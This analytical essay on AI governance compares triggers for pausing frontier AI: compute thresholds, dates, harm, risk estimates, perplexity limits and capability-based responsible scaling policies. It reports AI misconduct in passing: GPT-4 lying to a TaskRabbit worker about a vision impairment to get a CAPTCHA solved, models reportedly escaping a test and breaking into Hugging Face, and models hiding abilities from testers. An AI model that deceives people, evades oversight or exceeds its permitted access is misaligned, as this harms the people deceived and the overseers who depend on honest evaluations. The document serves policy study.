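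Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 (2025) sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

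Neither law requires anyone to stop at the limit. In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 to require developers to publish their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Compute determines which developers must closely examine their models' capabilities. The state must also review its definitions every year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.law, requires reviewers to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this, and compute does well on both criteria.

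Compute does much worse at tracking the danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 doesn't count a model below that line as a frontier model, however capable it is.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) took this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, but not necessarily the strongest ones, which may have used more compute. He supposed that one of those, Fable 5.0, needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods make each operation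 about three times as productive, in which case matching it would still take about 10^26 operations.

Nesov's arithmetic makes the disclosure less alarming, but it also shows how a compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient, regulators have to cut the limit to a third to cover the same capability. Each cut extends the limit to more harmless models and to smaller clusters, which are harder to find. A developer can also use compute in ways the limit doesn't cover, for example by letting a finished model work longer on each question.

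Compute has proved harder to check than the size of data centres suggests. Kaplan said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and Nesov revised his own estimate downwards after the disclosure. Inspectors inside a data centre would make better estimates than people working from prices and chip counts, but they would need access. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that auditors examine how companies divide their compute between capabilities research and other work, which makes compute the thing restrained rather than the trigger for restraint.

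### What satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice between limiting missile launchers, which they could count, and limiting warheads, which did the damage. In 1972, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun to fit single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and SALT I put no limit on them. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, and both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze. Warheads were left out partly because they were hard to verify, but also because the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and reluctant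 to give it up.

Training compute is like the launchers that SALT I limited, and a better algorithm is like the extra warheads that each missile could carry. SALT I still had some value, and its 1979 successor partly fixed the problem by counting every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. The European presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations works in a similar way. It treats compute, which can be counted, as a sign of hidden capability, and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

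### A date or a model generation

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly, but no leading developer paused.

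The 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. A date is easy for everyone to check and can't be faked. But the signatories didn't define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so competitors could not have known exactly what limit to stay below. Six months was also unrelated to any finding about safety. The pause could have ended before anyone understood the danger better, or continued after somebody had shown that the next model was harmless.

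A contributor to a September 2023 online debate about pausing AI compared an unconditional pause with one that depends on capability. The first would ban models above some amount of compute, roughly GPT-4's. In the contributor's scenario, the resources needed to destroy the world fall by a factor of about three each year, and regulators keep lowering the limit to match. Eventually they replace the pause with some other arrangement, or the limit becomes so low that somebody breaks it and builds AGI.

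The conditional version would let development continue until a model reached a set level on fairly standard tests. The contributor's example was autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Developers would pause when a model could do 80 per cent of the subtasks this requires with 80 per cent reliability, and would resume only after showing that the associated risks would not arise.

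Those figures leave some room for error. Suppose replication takes ten subtasks in a row, the model can attempt each only once, and failures are independent. A model that could do each subtask with 80 per cent reliability would complete the whole job about 11 per cent of the time, and one that could do only eight of the ten would never complete it. The pause would therefore begin before the model could replicate dependably. In practice the margin may be smaller, because a model may be able to retry and testers may miss a subtask that it could have done with more help.

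Most of the contributor's reasons for preferring the conditional version concern what people would gain by waiting:

- Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study.
- Society would have practised handling such models.
- Clearer evidence of danger would have strengthened the will to pause, so the pause itself might last longer.
- A conditional pause could win wider support, as METR also argued, and nobody would have to give up something they were already doing.

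The contributor also conceded that the unconditional pause has several advantages. It is easier to explain, which matters a great deal in public campaigning, where a message may be limited to about five words. It is easier to implement correctly, though governments routinely run more complicated rules. It is also simpler and therefore harder to game, which the contributor thought might matter in the longer run, though they did not expect the leading companies of 2023 to try gaming the rule. Finally, it carries less risk of failing to stop when models become catastrophically dangerous. To address that risk, the contributor suggested setting the capability trigger very low, for instance at passing ten or more of the tasks that METR was then using. But a trigger that cautious would drive sceptics away, as in the earlier illustration.

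One reply argued that governments will be far too late if they wait for an alarm before they start negotiating, because climate treaties can take a decade or more to convene and nuclear agreements between just two countries take years. This is a serious problem for a conditional pause if only the condition is in place, but a smaller one if the parties negotiate in advance what they will do when it is met.

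### Limits before any warning

Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draw a stronger conclusion in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect loss of control by default if developers soon build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because the field barely understands how its systems work and has no robust way to steer them. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and then to use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades.

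Later in 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's limit, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They chose compute because they don't expect tests to give reliable warning before a model becomes too dangerous to stop. If they are right, a capability threshold is worse than having none, because governments would wait for a warning and be reassured when none came. People can comply with a compute limit without recognising the danger.

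The restriction on research is essential to the plan. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^24 in four years. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would delay that capability by roughly four years, unless governments kept lowering the limit. Research is also much harder to monitor than data centres, because a new algorithm can fit on a laptop.

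The case for acting this early depends partly on whether dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, so people who expect gradual progress will find it weaker. The case also gives sceptics no reason to join. Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, partly allow for this when they write that building the means to halt should be uncontroversial, even though people may not agree on a halt. A government that favours capability thresholds could accept this, since it also needs a way to stop when a threshold is crossed. The two camps would then disagree only about when to use it.

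### Waiting for harm

Actual harm is a better measure of the danger than any forecast, and it also persuades people who ignore forecasts. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

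Harm is too late a trigger if the first serious case is a catastrophe. Policymakers could use smaller incidents instead, but then they have to say which ones count. SB 53 required developers to explain how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. A lower threshold would cover more incidents of this kind, but also ordinary software failures that are little evidence of catastrophic risk. The cause of harm can also be unclear. After an attack with a pathogen, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had helped, and a developer that suspected its model had would have good reason not to disclose it.

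### Evidence of bad intentions

Karnofsky's early sketches relied mainly on tests for misalignment. Evidence that a model has harmful aims would be very relevant to loss of control, but these tests don't address misuse. They are also least reliable when they are most needed, because a model capable enough to deceive its testers might show no sign of trouble. A clean result would therefore not reassure anyone who was already worried. When a model does misbehave, observers can agree on what it did and still disagree about whether it has a harmful aim or just pursued an ordinary task too stubbornly. Developers can also train away the behaviour that caused concern without removing its cause.

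Testers can assess a model's capability without knowing its motives. If a model fails to break into a computer network even when testers encourage and help it, it can't do so for reasons of its own either, unless it is hiding its ability.

### Estimated probability of catastrophe

Policymakers could set a limit on risk itself rather than on a proxy for it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Aviation regulators similarly require each type of catastrophic system failure in an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only for the harm it might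 lead to, but much harder to apply reliably.

Two assessors can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether a model exceeds a risk limit. Suppose the test shows that a model can coach amateurs through some hard steps in making a biological weapon. The first assessor thinks that 50 people a year would attempt an attack and that the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks then rises by 0.45 a year, from 0.05 to 0.5. The second thinks that only five people a year would try and that the model raises their chances from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, so the expected number rises by 0.01, from 0.005 to 0.015. If the limit were 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, the first assessor would stop the model and the second would release it.

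Two parties may honestly disagree about the risk, since no test of the model can show how many people want to attack. A trigger based on estimated risk therefore brings back the disagreement that a shared condition was meant to avoid. A developer that wants to proceed can also adjust its assumptions slightly until the estimate falls below the limit, and outsiders would find it hard to prove bad faith.

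Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. This seems sensible. It still requires guesswork, but at an earlier stage, when the parties can argue about it before any particular model is waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators are best suited to say how much risk is acceptable, and that risk estimates should influence decisions more directly if they become more reliable.

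### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. To score the result, they give the model text it has not seen, note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms of those probabilities. With the sign reversed, this average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

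loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from roughly 40 per cent for GPT-4 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

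Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One advantage over a compute limit is that perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. Developers can also measure loss before a model has finished its later training, and Kaplan notes that loss helps them forecast how strong the model will be.

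Nobody can tell in advance at what perplexity a dangerous ability will appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted most of what OpenAI did until late 2025.

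Kaplan made the same objection with figures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

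Kaplan also objected that developers could alter their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. He added that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

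Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A very capable model that assigned zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any test that included one. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler tricks are possible, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick at all. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then advance suddenly once somebody relaxed or broke it. They still favour the proposal because a limit that slows progress somewhat could become the first version of a better one. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, something Pachocki did not specify.

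How much a perplexity limit would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of the whole group, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a limit pushed the companies to put all their effort into later training.

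Kaplan would track perplexity but add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Most of these additions measure what a model can do.

### Why capability looked best in 2023

| Trigger | Tracks the danger? | Known before the harm? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less as methods improve | Yes, before training | Yes, with access to data centres | Partly |
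| Date or model generation | Hardly | Yes | The date, yes; "more powerful", no | Only if well defined |
| Actual harm | Yes | No | Often, but causes may be unclear | No, if developers can hide incidents |
| Evidence of misalignment | Only for loss of control | Not reliably | With difficulty | No |
| Estimated risk | Yes, if the estimate is right | Yes | Only the reasoning | No |
| Perplexity | Only for pretraining | Yes, during training | With shared test data and an auditor | Not without audits |
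| Capability | Closely, for the abilities tested | Usually, but after some training | With access to the model | Only if testing is thorough |

Compute has some advantages over capability as a trigger. It is easier to check, and developers know it sooner. When a capability test comes back positive, the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

In 2023 the choice of trigger depended more on who would agree to it. A proposed moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4 had just failed to stop any leading developer, and a limit on estimated risk would have required people to agree on how large the risk was, which was the question that divided them. They could make an if-then commitment based on capability without settling that question. The same kind of commitment could cover both misuse and loss of control, and it would still apply if someone learned to train the same model with a tenth of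 the compute.

These advantages depended on evaluations that were still at an early stage. In a later call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that the evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play.

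## How evaluations came to supply the condition, 2023 to 2025

At the start of 2023, a company might test a new model for dangerous abilities as one of many checks before release, but no developer had published a policy on how it would respond to a bad result. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks, and California required its largest developers to have one. Most of the twelve companies' policies named dangerous abilities.

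### From a release check to a condition for training

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The team, then called ARC Evals and later METR, tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, which included acquiring money and computing power and avoiding being shut down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers connected the model to a program that let it run code, then gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person or hiding its traces on a server. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

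OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC Evals, which ran the tests, could not train the model further on the tasks in question. It also did not test the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published that June, Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained how it tried to make up for this. The model had no good way to browse the web, so a person carried out its browsing commands. Testers also chose the best of several outputs, or corrected a particular kind of mistake, to see whether the model would then succeed. It still fell short: it could identify the steps of a phishing campaign, for instance, but took them in the wrong order, and its email linked to a website it had not yet built. By August the team had tested four agents built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's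 Claude on twelve tasks, and the agents could finish only the easiest.

In the same interview, Barnes described a rule that would turn this test into a trigger. Developers should scale up a model more capable than GPT-4 only if evaluators had found that it could not plausibly replicate itself, or if the developer could disclose some other argument that the larger model would be safe. Even then, they should scale up in fairly small steps and test at each one, rather than multiply training compute by a hundred at once. Barnes wanted the test done before a developer trained a much larger model, as well as before release, because a company's own use of a dangerous model could be almost as risky as selling it.

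*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea much wider backing in May. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They extended the list of abilities worth testing from replication to nine, among them cyberattack, weapons acquisition, manipulation and building new AI systems. They wrote that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if the results were worrying enough. They also advised developers to have other work ready for the idle computers and to avoid promising customers a release date.

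Shevlane and colleagues wanted two kinds of test, one for what a model can do and one for whether it is inclined to do harm. They expected the second kind to be harder to build. In the meantime, they offered a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under that assumption, a capability test alone could be enough to classify a model as highly dangerous.

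Shevlane and colleagues also considered what developers should tell one another. A detailed result might show competitors that they were falling behind and tempt them to neglect safety to catch up. The paper therefore suggested that developers report only when a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little else. It did not specify where those thresholds should be.

### The first scaling policies

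Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general proposal. The two had worked together, and both credited Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC, with a large part in the idea. METR said a good policy should have five components:

- Limits: the test results that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling.
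- Protections: the safeguards a developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early signs of the dangerous abilities.
- Response: a readiness to pause if abilities pass the limits and the safeguards can't catch up quickly.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to verify that the developer is keeping its word, and to criticise changes to the policy.

Barnes's rule had covered the first and third of these and part of the fourth. The main addition was the second, which told a developer what it could do to continue. METR thought adequate protections did not yet exist for some abilities. A policy might require an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could speed up the arrival of such a model by automating AI research.

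METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its limits if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause keeps a careful company from handing the lead to careless ones, but it also makes each company's restraint depend on its opinion of the others, which is much less public than a test result.

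Anthropic (2023) organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded on half of a set of autonomy tasks developed with advice from ARC Evals. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would pause training whenever a model's abilities were about to outgrow the company's security measures. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

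Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one check could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still be at only two thirds of that level. This margin depended on the estimate of one sixth being about right, which nobody could confirm.

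When a test triggered, Anthropic could continue if it already had the required security. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and installed the security for it. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them. If the study showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

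A company needs a provision for false alarms, because early tests are bound to be crude. But the provision lets a company that wants to continue decide whether the alarm was false. Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body of the company. Christiano liked the policy on the whole but wanted independent oversight of these decisions.

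Anthropic's escape clause was narrower than METR's. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

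### Why this condition was easy to adopt

Tests could be tried out sooner than a treaty, and some already existed. ARC Evals had tested its methods on GPT-4 and Claude, and Anthropic had used similar tests to conclude that a model like Claude 2 was below ASL-3.

A single company could also begin without waiting for the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was adopting its policy unilaterally and would like every frontier developer to do the same. METR hoped that companies would find the faults in their policies by using them, and that regulators could later draw on the procedures and hire the people who had run them.

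Nobody had to give up anything immediately, either. Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft it, argued that companies and governments will much more readily sacrifice possible future value than value they already have. He is probably right, and this explains much of the idea's success. But a promise that required so little of a company when it was made was weak evidence that the company would stop, as with the sceptic's promise in the earlier illustration.

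### One failed test for everybody

A company that pauses alone may achieve nothing except falling behind. At the end of September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous result at one developer should stop the others as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, and publishes no related research.
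3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards, while the others strengthen their own where necessary.
5. They all resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes this an arrangement for coalitional restraint rather than a set of parallel promises. It also gives every developer a stake in its rivals' safety work, since one developer's failure interrupts work at all of them. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the arrangement.

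| Version | What makes developers comply | How the others learn of a failure | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Published results | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | From the developer | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a shared auditor | From the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator's powers | From the regulator | The regulator |

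They liked the first version least and thought developers should eventually face a legal requirement. For the near term they favoured a mutual auditor, which would apply the same tests and thresholds to every participant. This would partly provide the shared public signal that cooperation needs.

Competition law is one obstacle, because it exists to prevent agreements like a joint halt to work by rival companies. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. They suggest that companies make their commitments separately, without discussing them, and let an auditor report a failed test to the others. These precautions might keep the companies out of court, but they rule out much of the discussion that parties normally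 use to assure one another that they will hold back. An explicit government exemption, which other industries have had, would be better.

Companies also have incentives to misuse or evade a pause. A leading company might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a company that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Others might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. Even a binding contract may not stop a company that would rather pay the penalty than pause. Alaga and Schuett propose secret test questions, protection for whistleblowers and penalties tied to revenue. These should help, though each relies on somebody outside the company having good information about what happens inside it.

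They did not specify how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another company's model must be to fall under it. The answers determine who has to stop. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, so agreement was broad even without these details.

### The dispute over pausing now

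Some people thought the whole approach conceded too much. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe attacked it in an online post. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture and had long argued publicly against building more powerful systems. The two claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly endorsed RSPs because a stop seemed politically impossible. They called this lying, and said it also hurt those who did ask for a stop, because politicians and investors could reply that most experts accepted further scaling. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive had used the RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

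Commenters objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person may want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody. That seems right as long as the person admits to preferring $20. Within days, two of the main advocates of RSPs made a similar admission.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause AI development immediately. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. He didn't want a pause to be the only option considered, because it would be costly and governments seemed unlikely to adopt it without much clearer evidence of danger. He said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that he would have significant reservations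 about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

Christiano estimated that very good RSPs, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. One reader found this wild, because they thought the danger depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be and a pause of a few years would not change it much. They thought even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 per cent. Christiano answered that he was imagining international regulation, under which the pause would last much longer if alignment proved very hard. His figure mainly reflected the chance of getting strong evidence of danger before a catastrophe. It was therefore not a forecast of the effect of voluntary company policies, although a casual reader could easily have taken it for one.

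In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built transformative AI soon and on the current path. He thought the world would pause now if everyone shared his views. But he worried that campaigning for a full pause might produce a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that left researchers free to improve algorithms and companies free to stockpile chips. Progress might then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He saw responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a chance for wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause, and people could revise those conditions later. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how far this had influenced his conclusion.

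Hubinger told the critics that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. A supporter of the March 2023 open letter replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressure as before to avoid pausing or to end the pause early. The supporter wanted developers to have to satisfy an outside body before proceeding, with no presumption that they would ever be able to do so.

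Leahy and Gabe were wrong to accuse at least these two authors of dishonesty, but their complaint about the effect on public debate was reasonable. METR edited its proposal on 26 October after readers worried that it seemed to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global one. In the new wording, METR said that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, now or in the future. That explanation reaches people who read the proposal closely, but a minister who hears only that the leading companies have a plan for "responsible scaling" may well conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

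### From one company to many, and into law

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and issued a statement on red lines for AI. It covered replication or self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of regulators. Most of the lines concerned capabilities that no AI system should have, though the one on power-seeking concerned behavior. The statement was not binding, but scientists from rival countries had endorsed much the same list of abilities that American and British developers were testing for.

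Governments brought the companies together two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among them. Before the next summit, in France in early 2025, each company was to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the strongest promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds.

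The Seoul commitments added a deadline and many more parties, but each company still chose its own thresholds. These were based on intolerable risk rather than capability, so a company could in principle comply without naming any capability. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The same month, Bengio, Hinton and others recommended if-then commitments in *Science*, asking companies to set out what they would do if they found red-line capabilities in their models. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) built on this with a proposal for states from Otto's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory. The United States, China and others would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Because the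 strongest states would have accepted the restriction themselves, they would have good reason to verify one another's compliance and to stop anyone else from building such a system.

Otto left it to government AI safety institutes to decide how close was too close. A reader complained that this was the crucial detail, and Otto acknowledged that others would have to fill it in. Under the proposal, developers could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. No existing capability test could support such a precise claim.

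By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes only ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories, leaving out Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, among others. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, eight contained conditions for halting development, and seven contained both. The other two policies with capability thresholds, Amazon's and xAI's, set conditions for halting deployment but not development.

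By then, law and official guidance had begun to adopt the practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks in which they publish their thresholds. This gives a company's thresholds some legal force, but the company still decides where to set them and what to do when a model crosses one.

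### What the authors wanted from it

People who agreed on capability thresholds wanted different things from them. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop together, and Otto wanted states to. Hubinger presented RSPs as the right way to pause, and imagined that companies might one day have to stop scaling until they could understand their models well enough to rule out deception. All of them sought restraint by several parties and would have used capability tests to decide when it was due.

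Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and promote the idea, gave a different account in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the revision. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulation could later adopt, and to build common knowledge about the risks. He did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, or better coordination between developers as a key purpose of the policies.

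This is largely consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2023, when he hoped that agreement on conditional pauses would lead to regulation, and with METR's escape clause. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's original policy, which committed the company in bold type to pause scaling whenever its safeguards fell behind, except in extreme emergencies. Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have understood this as a promise to pause unilaterally, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

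The two purposes call for different policies. A threshold meant to hurry a company's own engineers can work even if the company never pauses and no competitor notices. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know that the company will stop.

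## How a feared capability is turned into a test result

A company can keep a promise to stop at a capability threshold only if it can tell when a model has reached that threshold. The early policies defined their thresholds only in words. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, described a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. To apply that definition, someone has to decide who counts as a non-expert, how much help is significant, and what score on what test would show it.

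Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) divided this work into three steps for misuse. Anthropic would start with a threat model describing who might attempt an attack, what kind of attack and methods they might use, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. It would then work out which abilities in an AI model would raise the risk unacceptably above what it already is without one. Finally, it would look for something measurable that indicates a model has those abilities, or will have them after further scaling. Anthropic expected disagreement at every step, including over how much extra risk matters.

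Later steps can't correct an error in an early one, so if the threat model is wrong, even an accurate test will measure an ability that doesn't matter much.

### From an ideal trial to a set of questions

In his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky examined the case of a model that advises novices on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who can use the model. The danger also depends on things outside AI, since tight enough controls on materials might stop even a well-advised attacker.

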